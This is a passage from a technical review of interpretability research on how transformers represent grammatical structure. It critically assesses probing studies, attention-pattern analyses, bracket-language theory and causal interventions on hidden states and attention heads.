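The full probe shows that the labels are somewhere in the last layer. To locate them, Allen-Zhu and Li set most of the weights in the formula to zero. In the diagonal version, the probe for position *i* reads only the state at *i*. A slightly wider version also reads the two neighbouring states. At the last position of a phrase, these narrow probes predict the phrase's label almost perfectly for GPT-type models. In "abc", this would mean finding the X at "b" and the S at "c".

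This result places the labels where the routing claim requires them. It covers only positions where a phrase ends, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained separate probes to detect the boundaries. With the full probe, accuracy for the original GPT-2 on cfg3f is 98.3% at level 5, against 85.6% for the untrained network. At level 2, it is 99.7% against 99.4%. The level-2 comparison is nearly uninformative because a typical string has about 250 symbols and only two or three level-2 phrases, so a probe that always answered "no boundary" would be right about 99% of the time. Separate error rates for true boundaries and for other positions would be much more useful.

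Allen-Zhu and Li find that the boundary information is also mostly local, at the boundary itself or one position away. They note that deciding a boundary can in principle require looking further ahead, but say most can be decided early.

The grammars themselves must be partly responsible for this success. A causal model computes the state at the end of a phrase without access to later words. If the label is nearly always readable there, the words so far must nearly always determine it, at least given that a phrase ends there. Local ambiguity in these grammars therefore seems to arise inside a phrase and usually disappear by the time the phrase ends or soon afterwards. A left-to-right parser that kept only a few analyses could do well on such strings, and its states would also contain the right label at the end of each phrase. The probe results are therefore much stronger evidence against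 pattern matching in a small window than against a parser of that kind.

### Parse trees in masked models

Zhao and colleagues probed the RoBERTa models they had trained on sentences from their English PCFG. Earlier researchers had probed models trained on real text, where a probe can pick up on meaning. In "ate the soup with a spoon", for example, knowing that people eat with spoons helps attach "with a spoon" to "ate". Sentences from a PCFG contain only the cues of this kind that its rules encode.

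Their first probe predicts one number for each word, and the full sequence of numbers is enough to build an unlabelled tree. The depth of a pair of neighbouring words is the distance from the root to the smallest phrase that contains both. The target for word *i* is the depth of the pair (*i*, *i* + 1) minus the depth of the pair (*i* − 1, *i*). In "abc", the smallest phrase around "a" and "b" is X, at depth 1, and the smallest phrase around "b" and "c" is S, at depth 0, so the target for "b" is −1. In "dbc" it is +1. The sign shows whether "b" groups more closely with the word before it or the word after it.

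The probe takes the hidden states of the word and the end-of-sentence marker as input. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear version and a neural network version with 16 hidden units on 10,000 sentences. The table gives sentence F1 for the neural network version. "Best layer" means the layer with the highest F1.

| Input to the probe | PCFG sentences | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer model, best layer | 73.7 | 71.3 |
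| 1-layer model, best layer | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Layer 0, word and its two neighbours | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Layer 0, word and end marker | 39.1 | 39.3 |
| *Exact inside-outside, no probe* | 81.6 | 78.8 |

Most of the rise that Zhao and colleagues emphasise on PCFG sentences, from about 39 to about 74, can be achieved without parsing. A probe that sees three adjacent words and their positions, before the transformer has processed them, reaches 62.7. Zhao and colleagues call this result surprising, and they did not use the three-word input for their main results partly because a good baseline for it is hard to find.

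If we measure from 62.7 instead, the 12-layer model covers about 58% of the distance to exact inside-outside, and the one-layer model about 11%. The first number is probably somewhat too low, because probes with the three-word input also do better on the later layers. The comparison still supports the view that the deeper model computes some structure beyond adjacent words, but the effect to explain is much smaller.

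F1 is also a poor measure of how well a probe recovers long phrases, because it counts all spans equally and half of the phrases in a balanced binary tree have only two words. A probe can therefore get a respectable score while missing most of the upper tree, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

### Inside-outside probabilities in masked models

To test whether hidden states encode information about longer spans and the quantities the algorithm itself computes, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each span length. Each probe takes the last-layer states at the first and last words of a span as input and predicts a normalised marginal probability. This target is the marginal of the span's most likely nonterminal divided by the largest such marginal in the sentence. The largest marginal belongs to the root over the whole sentence and equals the sentence's probability, so the target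 is the chart's posterior probability for the span's most likely nonterminal.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between prediction and target on the treebank. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Span length in words | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, linear probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 12 layers, neural probe | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
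| 1 layer, neural probe | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The correlations are much higher than those from layer 0, and they barely change when the probe is trained on PCFG sentences and tested on the treebank. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that the inside-outside algorithm computes.

The one-layer model is a problem for the stronger reading, in which the model runs something like the algorithm. A single layer can't build entries for short spans and then combine them, step by step, into the entry for a ten-word span. Yet its correlation for ten-word spans is 0.68, compared with 0.77 for twelve layers. A model with twelve layers but only three attention heads reaches only 0.61. Most of the correlation must therefore come from cues that the model can gather in one step, such as which words tend to begin and end phrases. The remaining 0.09 might reflect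 repeated combination.

Rank correlations support the same conclusion. In the 12-layer model, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values, is 0.71 for two-word spans and 0.43 for ten-word spans. Most ten-word spans in a sentence are not phrases and have posteriors close to zero. A probe that identified the likely phrases but could not order the unlikely ones would therefore have a fairly high Pearson correlation and a low Spearman correlation. Such a probe would be recovering the likely tree rather than a table of graded probabilities.

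The linear probe does far worse than the neural one on long spans. This may be because the model stores the posteriors in a non-linear form, or because the neural probe computes part of the answer itself.

### How much the probe does by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary receives a random label, and the probe is trained to predict these labels from the hidden states. Because the labels are random, high accuracy shows only that the probe can memorise them. "Selectivity" is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

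Zhao and colleagues applied this test to their tree probe on the treebank, giving each word a random label of −1, 0 or 1:

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 0 | 0.606 | 0.758 | −0.152 |
| Linear, layer 1 | 0.760 | 0.677 | 0.083 |
| Linear, layer 9 | 0.801 | 0.595 | 0.206 |
| Neural, layer 0 | 0.616 | 0.861 | −0.245 |
| Neural, layer 1 | 0.771 | 0.793 | −0.022 |
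| Neural, layer 6 | 0.815 | 0.653 | 0.162 |

The table shows the most selective layer for each probe. The neural probe is slightly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so the linear probe is more trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues report that control tasks and sensitivity also agree for the probability probes. However, the highest correlations all come from the neural version.

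Selectivity can rise because a layer preserves word identity less clearly, even if it encodes no more of the parse. From layer 1 to layer 9, the linear probe's selectivity increases by 0.123, but only 0.041 of that comes from higher accuracy on the real task. The rest comes from lower accuracy on the control task, whose labels depend on which word is present, information that later layers preserve less clearly.

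These control tasks also can't detect a probe that combines neighbouring words, because each control label depends on only one word. The three-word input at layer 0 tests for this, so it is the more revealing check here. For the phrase labels in cfg3f, the untrained network is a similar check, since its random layers provide non-linear mixtures of nearby symbols. But training produces better local features than random layers do, so a stricter baseline would be a network trained on the same strings with access to only the last 20 symbols or so. If a probe on that network scored close to 90% at level 2, the full model's score would no longer be evidence of long-range structure.

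### Do masked models lack deep structure?

The two papers appear to disagree. Zhao and colleagues find inside-outside quantities in masked models, while Allen-Zhu and Li report that such models may not learn the upper levels of the tree well. They argue that this is because a model needs only the nearby symbols to fill in a masked one.

Much of the conflict disappears when phrases are compared by length. A cfg3f string grows to about 250 symbols in six rounds of rewriting, so each round multiplies its length by about 2.5. A phrase at level 5 has about 6 symbols, one at level 4 about 16, and one at level 2 about 100. Zhao and colleagues' longest spans have 10 words, which puts them between levels 5 and 4. At those levels DeBERTa scores 99.6% and 96.3%, higher than any of the GPT-type models. It falls behind only at levels 3 and 2, where phrases are longer than a typical sentence in Zhao and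 colleagues' study. Both sets of experiments find structure in masked models at the phrase lengths they share.

What remains is why DeBERTa does poorly near the root. Long context cannot be the whole reason. On cfg3i, half of the strings have more than 307 symbols, compared with 247 on cfg3f, and yet DeBERTa's states yield the labels at levels 3 and 2 with 99.2% and 99.4% accuracy. On cfg3b and cfg3h it also exceeds 99% at every level. Its accuracy near the root drops only on the two hardest grammars, where each nonterminal has at least three rules instead of two or so:

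| DeBERTa | Median length | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 278 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| cfg3i | 307 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| cfg3h | 238 | 99.7 | 100 |
| cfg3g | 258 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| cfg3f | 247 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

Grammar difficulty is thus the better-supported explanation, and Allen-Zhu and Li's general statement about masked models is broader than their results support. Their account of the cause is also incomplete, because if a masked model could ignore everything beyond the nearest 20 symbols, computing the top of the tree would help it no more on cfg3i than on cfg3f.

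A possible reply is that DeBERTa never computes the top levels and the full probe assembles them from lower labels across the string. Assembling them would be easier when each nonterminal has fewer rules. In support of this, the narrow probes don't find the upper labels at phrase ends in DeBERTa. But we have no particular reason to expect a model that reads in both directions to store a label at the last word of a phrase. Zhao and colleagues' second construction, for example, keeps its outside probabilities at the first word.

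For a fair comparison, researchers could train a masked and a causal model on the same grammars and report accuracy by phrase length. They could also use the exact algorithm to measure how often a symbol more than 20 positions away changes the probabilities for a masked symbol. If such changes are as rare on cfg3i as on cfg3f, the local-context explanation fails.

### From short phrases to long ones across the layers

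Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their probes at each of the 12 layers and found that labels closer to the root can be read only from deeper layers. A bottom-up parser would also produce those labels later.

Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) describe a similar progression in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*. They trained GPT-type transformers on strings from PCFGs until the predictions closely matched the true next-word distribution. Using probes, they found that the hidden states contain information used by classical parsing algorithms. Early layers accumulate local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary that the model uses to predict the next word.

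They also construct a transformer that parses binary PCFGs and whose depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the string. In a balanced binary tree, this means one round of combination per level, so 64 words need six rounds. They report that the trained models closely mirror the construction in both their predictions and their internal representations.

This is more specific than showing that some information is readable, because the construction specifies in advance what each layer should contain. But Parley points out that the experiments used one fixed tree shape. With a known tree, parsing is belief propagation, and the model never has to determine where a phrase begins. A match with the construction therefore can't show that a transformer fills a chart. The "compact summary" would also fit a model that keeps only a belief state.

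Parley applied linear probes to the hidden state at the last word of a phrase, in transformers trained on trees of varying shape with three rounds of rewriting. For the largest phrases, accuracy in predicting the label stops rising at about the middle of the network, at layer 3 of 6 or layer 6 of 12. The number of layers the model takes to reach the top of the tree therefore depends on how many layers it has, rather than on the number of levels in the grammar. In Zhao and colleagues' RoBERTa models, tree F1 levels off at layer 3 or 4 of 12, far earlier than it could if the model used one layer per span length. Short phrases can be read at earlier layers than long ones in these networks, but not at the layers that any particular construction would predict.

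Although Parley's models were trained on many tree shapes, the label probes were applied to test strings of only one shape, in which every rule has three children. The probed phrases always end at words 9, 21 and 24, so the probe had to recover a label but not a boundary.

Parley claims that the second half of the network performs the outside pass. The evidence is a probe on the last position that predicts the hidden word, and its loss falls layer by layer until it reaches the optimum. Many algorithms would produce the same improvement, but the order in which phrase labels become readable would be a more specific test. To predict the last word, the outside pass needs outside values only for phrases that end at the last position, and it computes them from the root downwards. A probe for the nonterminals of those phrases should therefore succeed first for the largest phrase, then for the smaller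 ones inside it, and last for the word. If the labels became readable in the opposite order, Parley's claim about the second half would be wrong.

### Entries outside the correct tree

None of these targets can distinguish a model that computes a full chart from one that tracks a single tree as it reads. Allen-Zhu and Li probe only the backbone. Zhao and colleagues predict posteriors, which are zero for any entry that is not part of any complete parse. Parley probes only for the true tree's labels and the last word. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* uses a fixed tree, so its calculation leaves out spans that cut across the tree's phrases.

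A direct test would be to probe the hidden state at the end of a span for every nonterminal that could generate the span, including those that the context excludes. For the Y over "bc" in "abc", the probe would read the state at "c". The test would need many strings in which the earlier words rule out a Y at that position, some where the span still matches the rules for Y and some where it doesn't. A CKY chart would contain Y only for the spans that match, while an Earley parser would not predict Y in either group, so its chart would not record the difference.

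The spans have to be long, and even then a model may retain enough information about the words for a probe to compute part of the answer itself. Comparing the model with an untrained network, or with one trained on short windows, is therefore as necessary here as it is when probing for the correct tree.

Entries that are ruled out only by later words are easier to find but provide weaker evidence. In a causal model, the hidden state at a position does not change as the model reads later words, so a probe may still find such an entry there long after it has been ruled out. Finding one would be evidence against a parser that commits to one analysis, but it would not favour a chart over an Earley parser.

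Experimenters can change the number of off-tree entries in Parley's grammars by adjusting the ambiguity parameter *f*. Parley's published code already runs the inside pass on these grammars, which produces the labels the probe would need.

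## Evidence from attention patterns

Probes recover phrase labels at the ends of phrases, but they don't show whether the model uses those labels at other positions. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also measured where their GPT-type models attend. They found that phrase ends get more attention than distance alone would explain, and they count this as evidence for the routing claim.

### The memory read

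Their example grammar contains the rules 11 → 8 8, 8 → 3 1 1 and 8 → 1 2, so 11 can generate the string "3 1 1 1 2". The first 8 ends at the third symbol and the second at the fifth. If the model stores each label at the end of its phrase, the label 11 belongs at the fifth symbol. That position already has the second 8, but computing 11 there also requires the information that another 8 ended just before this one began. That information is at the third position, so the fifth has to attend to it.

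For any rule a → b c, the end of c has to read from the end of b in this way. The distance between them is the length of c, which varies. In "1 2 3 1 1", which has the same two phrases in the opposite order, the fifth position has to read from the second. A phrase directly above the terminals has two or three symbols, but a phrase just below the root can have 32 to 243. A head that always looked the same distance back would usually miss the right position. The obvious solution is to use heads whose attention moves with the phrase ends.

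To predict the next symbol, the model has to read from further back. After the first 8 in "3 1 1 1 2", a second 8 can follow if an 11 could have started where the first 8 started. That information is stored at the last symbol before the first 8, so the model has to read from that position when it reaches the end of the 8.

### What Allen-Zhu and Li measured

Allen-Zhu and Li first averaged each head's attention weights by the distance between tokens. Distance was the main influence on the weights, even in the original GPT-2, which uses absolute position embeddings. Some heads attend mostly to nearby positions, while others attend to positions much further back.

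Neighbouring phrase ends would therefore get a lot of attention from each other simply because they are close. To remove this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight for each distance, separately for each head in each layer:

$$B_{j\to i}=A_{j\to i}-\bar A_{j-i}.$$

Here $A_{j\to i}$ is the weight that position *j* gives to position *i*, and $\bar A_{j-i}$ is the average over many strings and all pairs of positions that far apart. A positive *B* means that *i* gets more attention than positions at that distance usually do. They then averaged *B* over different sets of pairs:

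- Over all readers *j*, *B* is highest when *i* is exactly at the end of a phrase, and it drops quickly one or two positions to either side.
- Over pairs near phrase ends of the same level, *B* is highest when both positions are exactly at the ends. The peak is sharper for *i* than for *j*. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the model may need a few more symbols to tell whether a phrase has ended at *j*.
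- Over pairs of phrase ends at any two levels, *B* is highest for the most closely adjacent ends and falls as more phrases come between them. Different layers show this preference for different levels.

Allen-Zhu and Li find the preference for adjacent ends in both kinds of read. They classify each position by the largest phrase that ends there. When b and c combine into a, c and a end at the same position, so the reading position ends a larger phrase than the position it reads from. When the model predicts the next symbol, the reading position usually ends the smaller phrase.

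These results describe statistical tendencies of attention heads. An average of 0.05 could mean a slight preference in every string or a very strong one in a few. Allen-Zhu and Li also did not trace a particular label from one hidden state to another, which an account of a circuit would require.

The subtraction also leaves part of the distance effect in place. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, normalised to sum to one. If distance and content make separate contributions to the score, their effects on the weight multiply, so that roughly $A_{j\to i}=f(j-i)\,g(i)$. Subtracting the average for the distance then gives

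$$B_{j\to i}=f(j-i)\,\big(g(i)-\bar g\big),$$

which still depends on distance. Suppose a head gives phrase ends 1.5 times the usual weight at every distance, and the usual weight is 0.10 at five positions back and 0.01 at fifty. *B* is then 0.05 for the near end and 0.005 for the far one. The head appears to favour adjacent ends strongly, although its preference for phrase ends is the same everywhere. Dividing by the average instead of subtracting it would remove this effect.

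A preference for certain symbols could also look like a preference for phrase ends. In the example grammar's rules for 8 and 9, the symbol 3 appears five times but ends only one rule, while 1 appears eight times and ends four. A head that gave more weight to 1s than to 3s would favour phrase ends even if it had no information about phrases. Comparing phrase ends with other positions that have the same symbol at the same distance would control for this.

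### Models whose attention cannot follow phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two variants whose attention weights do not depend on the symbols, so neither can direct its attention to a phrase end. GPT_pos has the same design as their model with relative attention, except that its learned weights depend only on the distance between positions. GPT_uni doesn't learn any attention weights. Each of its eight heads takes a plain average over a fixed window of the preceding 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 or 255 symbols.

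Both still learn the grammars well. The table gives the KL divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities, with the grammars ordered from easiest to hardest:

| Grammar | Relative attention | GPT_pos | GPT_uni | GPT_uni ÷ relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |
| cfg3i | 0.00014 | 0.00015 | 0.00021 | 1.5 |
| cfg3h | 0.00023 | 0.00027 | 0.00036 | 1.6 |
| cfg3g | 0.00034 | 0.00058 | 0.00069 | 2.0 |
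| cfg3f | 0.00043 | 0.00093 | 0.00112 | 2.6 |

The original GPT-2 can attend to tokens based on their content, yet its divergence on cfg3f (0.00455) is four times that of GPT_uni. Over a typical cfg3f string, GPT_uni's divergence adds up to 0.28, so it assigns at least 76% of its probability to grammatical strings, compared with 90% for relative attention.

Probes recover phrase labels as accurately from GPT_uni, a variant with fixed attention, as from the model with relative attention. On cfg3f, the two models' accuracy on phrase boundaries also differs by at most 0.1 points at any level. These scores come from a probe that reads the whole string, so they don't show that GPT_uni keeps its labels in the same places as the other model.

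Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from the divergences that attention by position alone is not enough to learn these grammars. But in their tables, a model whose attention does not follow phrase ends builds an equally readable parse and predicts nearly as well as a GPT, even though attention that follows phrase ends is supposed to explain how a GPT builds the parse and uses it to predict. The tables therefore support the inference, which Allen-Zhu and Li do not draw, that content-dependent attention is not necessary for either result.

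Even so, GPT_uni could contain a dynamic program. Its feed-forward networks still respond to content, so they could write "an 8 ends here" into a position's hidden state when that is true and write nothing otherwise. A head that averages over the last seven positions would pick up this entry even if the other six had none, and comparing windows of different lengths would show roughly where it came from. The model would then perform the memory read, but the selection would happen when the entry is written and would not appear in the attention map. The routing claim could therefore be true of GPT_uni even though every attention-based test would fail.

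Models with ordinary attention may still use content-dependent reads, which GPT_uni cannot do. The fairest comparison is between relative attention and GPT_pos, because GPT_uni also has wider hidden states (1,024 numbers instead of 768). Content-dependent attention cuts the divergence by more than half on cfg3f but brings no gain on cfg3b, and the benefit grows with the difficulty of the grammar. Each model was trained only once, so the small differences on the easier grammars may be noise, but the overall trend is fairly clear.

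Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li also suggests that content-dependent attention can help. On the original cfg3i, the model with relative attention and GPT_pos had scored almost the same. Allen-Zhu and Li then replaced the grammar's three terminals with overlapping sets of words, 90 words in all, so that one word could stand for several terminals. When the words in a set were equally likely, 97.8% of the strings generated by the model with relative attention were grammatical, compared with 90.1% for GPT_pos. When some words were more common than others, the scores were 92.9% for relative attention, 82.6% for GPT_pos and 64.4% for GPT_uni. However, every model scored close to 100% with 300 overlapping words, so overlap doesn't always give content-dependent attention an advantage.

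### Bracket languages and the limits of reading attention maps

GPT_uni is a single case, but Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove a more general result for a simpler language. They call a method myopic if it examines one component of a network at a time, such as one head's attention or one weight matrix. Their language, bounded Dyck, consists of balanced brackets of several types with a limit on nesting depth. The textbook method keeps the open brackets on a stack, so a researcher might expect each position to attend to the latest unmatched bracket. Earlier researchers had found such stack-like attention in trained models.

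Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers in which the first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. They ask which attention patterns in the second layer allow perfect prediction at every length. Under mild conditions, the answer is any pattern that satisfies a "balance condition":

$$\big(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}}\big)^{\top}W_K^{\top}W_Q\,\big(e_{r}-e_{r'}\big)=0.$$

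The vectors $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and $e_r$ and $e_{r'}$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets that might serve as the query. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ determine the attention scores. The condition allows an opening bracket and its partner to have different scores, as long as the difference is the same for every closing bracket used as the query. It does not require the model to attend to the latest unmatched bracket.

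The proof relies on the fact that a matched pair of brackets has no effect on what can come next. If each pair left a non-zero contribution in the attention output, inserting more and more copies would make these contributions outweigh everything else, and the model could no longer determine which bracket was still open. The contributions of the two brackets must therefore cancel, which requires the balance condition.

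Even uniform attention satisfies the condition. Each opening bracket can contribute a vector for its type and depth, and its matching closing bracket can contribute the negative of that vector. In "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel, which leaves the vector for "[". The feed-forward network can then predict that the next closing bracket must be "]". Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate the language at any length this way. Every position attends equally to all earlier ones, so the attention map contains no information about the brackets.

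Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result, since a trained model only comes close to the optimum. For strings of length *N*, a sufficiently small loss guarantees that the leftover contribution of a matched pair, relative to that of a whole prefix, is at most a constant divided by *N*. Near-optimal models can therefore have a wide range of attention patterns, and the paper describes the attention of a single layer as potentially "nearly randomized".

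Training could still favour the stack-like solution. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. Wen and colleagues then compared the attention matrices, on one string, of models that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 40 starting points, the average squared difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random attention patterns. Fixing the first layer to output only bracket type and depth reduced the average to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on how much freedom the rest of the network has.

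The balance condition was more informative than the look of the attention maps. Among models with the fixed first layer, those that violated it less tended to do better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training the models to ignore added matched pairs reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. (The correlation disappeared in a second experiment on unfinished bracket strings, but the extra training still helped.)

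An attention pattern that is easy to interpret can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy bracket strings, and it reached over 96% accuracy. Some of its layers attended mainly to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying. A transformer can copy without attention because each position's content passes directly from layer to layer. The predictions of Allen-Zhu and Li's models may likewise not depend on their phrase-end attention.

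Weight matrices have the same problem. Wen and colleagues prove that setting some weights of a large enough random transformer to zero can make it approximate any given smaller one. Two networks produced this way can compute different functions but share a weight matrix, so that matrix alone can't reveal what either network does. Wen and colleagues add that their results don't contradict research that traces whole circuits, and that interpretable attention can emerge. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, for example, blocking attention to the latest unclosed bracket ruined the models' accuracy.

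### How much changes with local ambiguity

The best reply to Wen and colleagues is that brackets are a special case. A matched pair cancels out, and depth identifies the bracket that matters, so a sum over the whole prefix contains everything the model needs. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) study what such sums can do. In C-RASP, one of the theories they compare, positions exchange information only by counting how many earlier positions have some property, which is what uniform attention can compute. They prove that C-RASP programs need exponential size for a retrieval task that ordinary attention solves efficiently, and find the same gap in trained transformers. Bounded-depth brackets, by contrast, are also easy under a theory in which each head reads exactly one position. We can therefore infer little from success on brackets about the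 kind of attention a harder task needs.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, show the contrast within one set of experiments. Their MixiT model has random attention weights that never change and don't depend on the input. Another variant, Frozen-QK, keeps the matrices that compute attention scores at their random starting values, but its attention still depends on content. The table gives accuracy in percent:

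| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising balanced brackets | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Looking up the value paired with a key | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Chained look-ups | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |

In the last task, the model finds the previous occurrence of a token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats the step from there. MixiT matches the standard transformer on brackets but fails on both kinds of look-up. It also does worse on ordinary text, with a log perplexity of 4.08 on educational web pages, compared with 3.05 for the standard model and 3.16 for Frozen-QK. Content-dependent attention thus matters for look-up and ordinary text, even when the matrices that compute it are untrained.

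Parsing a locally ambiguous grammar is more like a look-up than bracket matching. The model must keep a finished phrase's label, because the label determines what the phrase can combine with. It also has to match positions, since a → b c applies only if b ends where c begins. In "3 3 1 1", a phrase labelled 9 may end at the second symbol, or one labelled 8 at the third. A plain average over the window would mix these labels without preserving which phrase ended where, unless the model encoded the positions as well.

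If this reasoning is right, fixed attention should fall further behind as ambiguity increases, and the divergences from cfg3b to cfg3f fit that prediction. But the gap is modest even on cfg3f, the most ambiguous of these grammars. The grammar's limited depth and string length may help explain this, because a model with 12 layers and eight window sizes has many ways to locate a phrase end within a few hundred symbols. The reply therefore weakens the analogy with brackets but does not show that the models with ordinary attention need to read from phrase ends.

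Allen-Zhu and Li's evidence is also broader than the single attention maps that Wen and colleagues criticise. The same attention patterns appear across several grammars, and the models favour the positions where probes find the labels. This makes coincidence less likely, though preferences for nearby positions and certain symbols could also recur across grammars.

Local ambiguity also makes it possible to test whether the models attend to the ends of phrases outside the correct tree. A bottom-up chart parser has to read from the ends of both the 9 over "3 3" and the 8 over "3 3 1", even if earlier words rule one of them out. Allen-Zhu and Li classify positions only by the phrases in the correct tree, so the ends of off-tree phrases count as ordinary positions in their averages. A better test would compare attention to true and off-tree ends at the same distance, with the same symbols around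 them. Similar attention to both would fit a full chart. Much stronger attention to true ends would suggest that the model uses earlier words to discard analyses as it reads, which would count against the claim that these models approximately implement the inside algorithm.

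## Evidence from interventions on hidden states and attention heads

Probes can find information that a model never uses, because training does not penalise it for encoding unused information. To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the output changes.

### Ways to intervene

The least precise method is ablation, which switches off a head or a whole layer, for example by replacing its output with zeros, and measures how much accuracy falls. This shows whether accuracy depends on the component, but not what the component does. Attention knockout is more precise because it blocks a single connection. It sets one attention score to minus infinity, so that no information passes directly from position *i* to position *j* in that head, while the rest of the head works as before.

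Erasure removes a property instead of a component. The experimenter fits a probe, finds the directions in which it reads the property, and subtracts that part of the hidden state:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,UU^{\top}h.$$

The columns of *U* are the probe's directions, and setting α = 1 removes them completely. If the model uses the property, its predictions should then get worse. Elazar and colleagues called this kind of test "amnesic probing" in 2021. Removing any part of a hidden state can worsen predictions, so researchers usually compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

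In swapping, also called activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies all or part of a hidden state from one run into the other, so the inserted values are ones the model itself produced.

Causal abstraction uses swaps of hidden states to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory, partly as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four input items, where the answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for this task first computes a variable *V* that records whether the first pair matches. For "p p q q" the answer is "yes", but replacing *V* with its value for "p r q q" changes the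 answer to "no". A network implements this algorithm, in the sense of causal abstraction, if copying the corresponding part of its hidden state from one run to the other changes its answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

A variable rarely occupies neurons of its own, so researchers first transform the hidden state with an invertible map φ, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform back:

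$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_V,\;\phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The standard choice for φ is a rotation. Researchers find it by training it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

### Readable and unused signals in bracket models

Brackets are a simple test case for these methods because the correct closing bracket depends on a single earlier symbol. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on balanced strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket and up to 18 levels of nesting. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, and accuracy was at least 98.2%.

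They looked for the nesting depth, the distance between two brackets in the parse tree, and the latest unclosed bracket. The table compares how well they could read each one with how much accuracy fell when they interfered with it.

| Quantity | How well it can be read | Intervention | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 71–89% of variance | Erase its direction | 0 |
| Tree distance | Correlation of 0.35 | Erase 2 of 64 dimensions | 0 |
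| Latest unclosed bracket | 99.99% accuracy | Block second-layer attention to it | 96.7 |
| *Control* | | Block attention to a random position | 1.4 |

Sharma and colleagues tested when information about an opening bracket's type reaches the position where the model predicts the closing bracket. They replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, kept the cases where this made the model close with the wrong bracket, and copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one. At the prediction position, copying the state from just before the second layer's attention corrected none of the errors, while copying the state from just after it corrected all of them. They point out that the second result is guaranteed, because everything the model computes after that step follows from the copied state. The first result is more informative, since it shows that the bracket's type is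 missing from this position until the second layer's attention brings it there.

The attention result is strong, but the evidence that the models don't use depth and distance is weaker than the table suggests. The table compares different interventions. Sharma and colleagues erased directions for depth and distance but blocked a connection for the latest unclosed bracket. They also erased the direction for the latest unclosed bracket, which did far less damage than blocking the connection. The model needs information about which type of bracket is open to choose the right closing bracket, so the erasure must have left most of that information usable. Erasing depth could fail in the same way.

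The score also can't detect one likely use of depth. The program that generates the strings must close a bracket at the maximum depth, so depth affects whether another can open. A model that had lost track of depth might wrongly predict whether an opening bracket can come next and still choose the right type of closing bracket.

For tree distance, there is little to erase. The probe's predictions are worse than always guessing the average (R² = −0.17). The probe also uses 32 dimensions, and the damage grows as more of them go:

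| Dimensions erased | Probe's directions (points lost) | Random directions (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance does not drive the predictions. The table shows that the probe's directions matter less than random ones, but a 46-point loss doesn't show that the model can do without them.

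In an appendix, they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine the attention scores. Attention to the latest unclosed bracket then fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from a starting value of nearly 1. They infer that the attention mechanism probably uses the decoded geometry after all, although they give no figure for random directions in this test. The results may conflict because the probes read the output of the last layer, where erasing a direction comes too late to affect where the model attends.

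Attention knockout could also test the routing claim. If phrase-end attention does what Allen-Zhu and Li propose, blocking it should stop the larger phrase's label from forming, while blocking attention to an ordinary position at the same distance should not.

### Editing parse states in GPT-2

In an earlier experiment, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) altered the parse itself, in models trained on ordinary text (*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*). They tried to switch GPT-2 from one reading of the sentence opening "Even though the band left the party" to the other. The party can be what the band left, or the subject of a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on".

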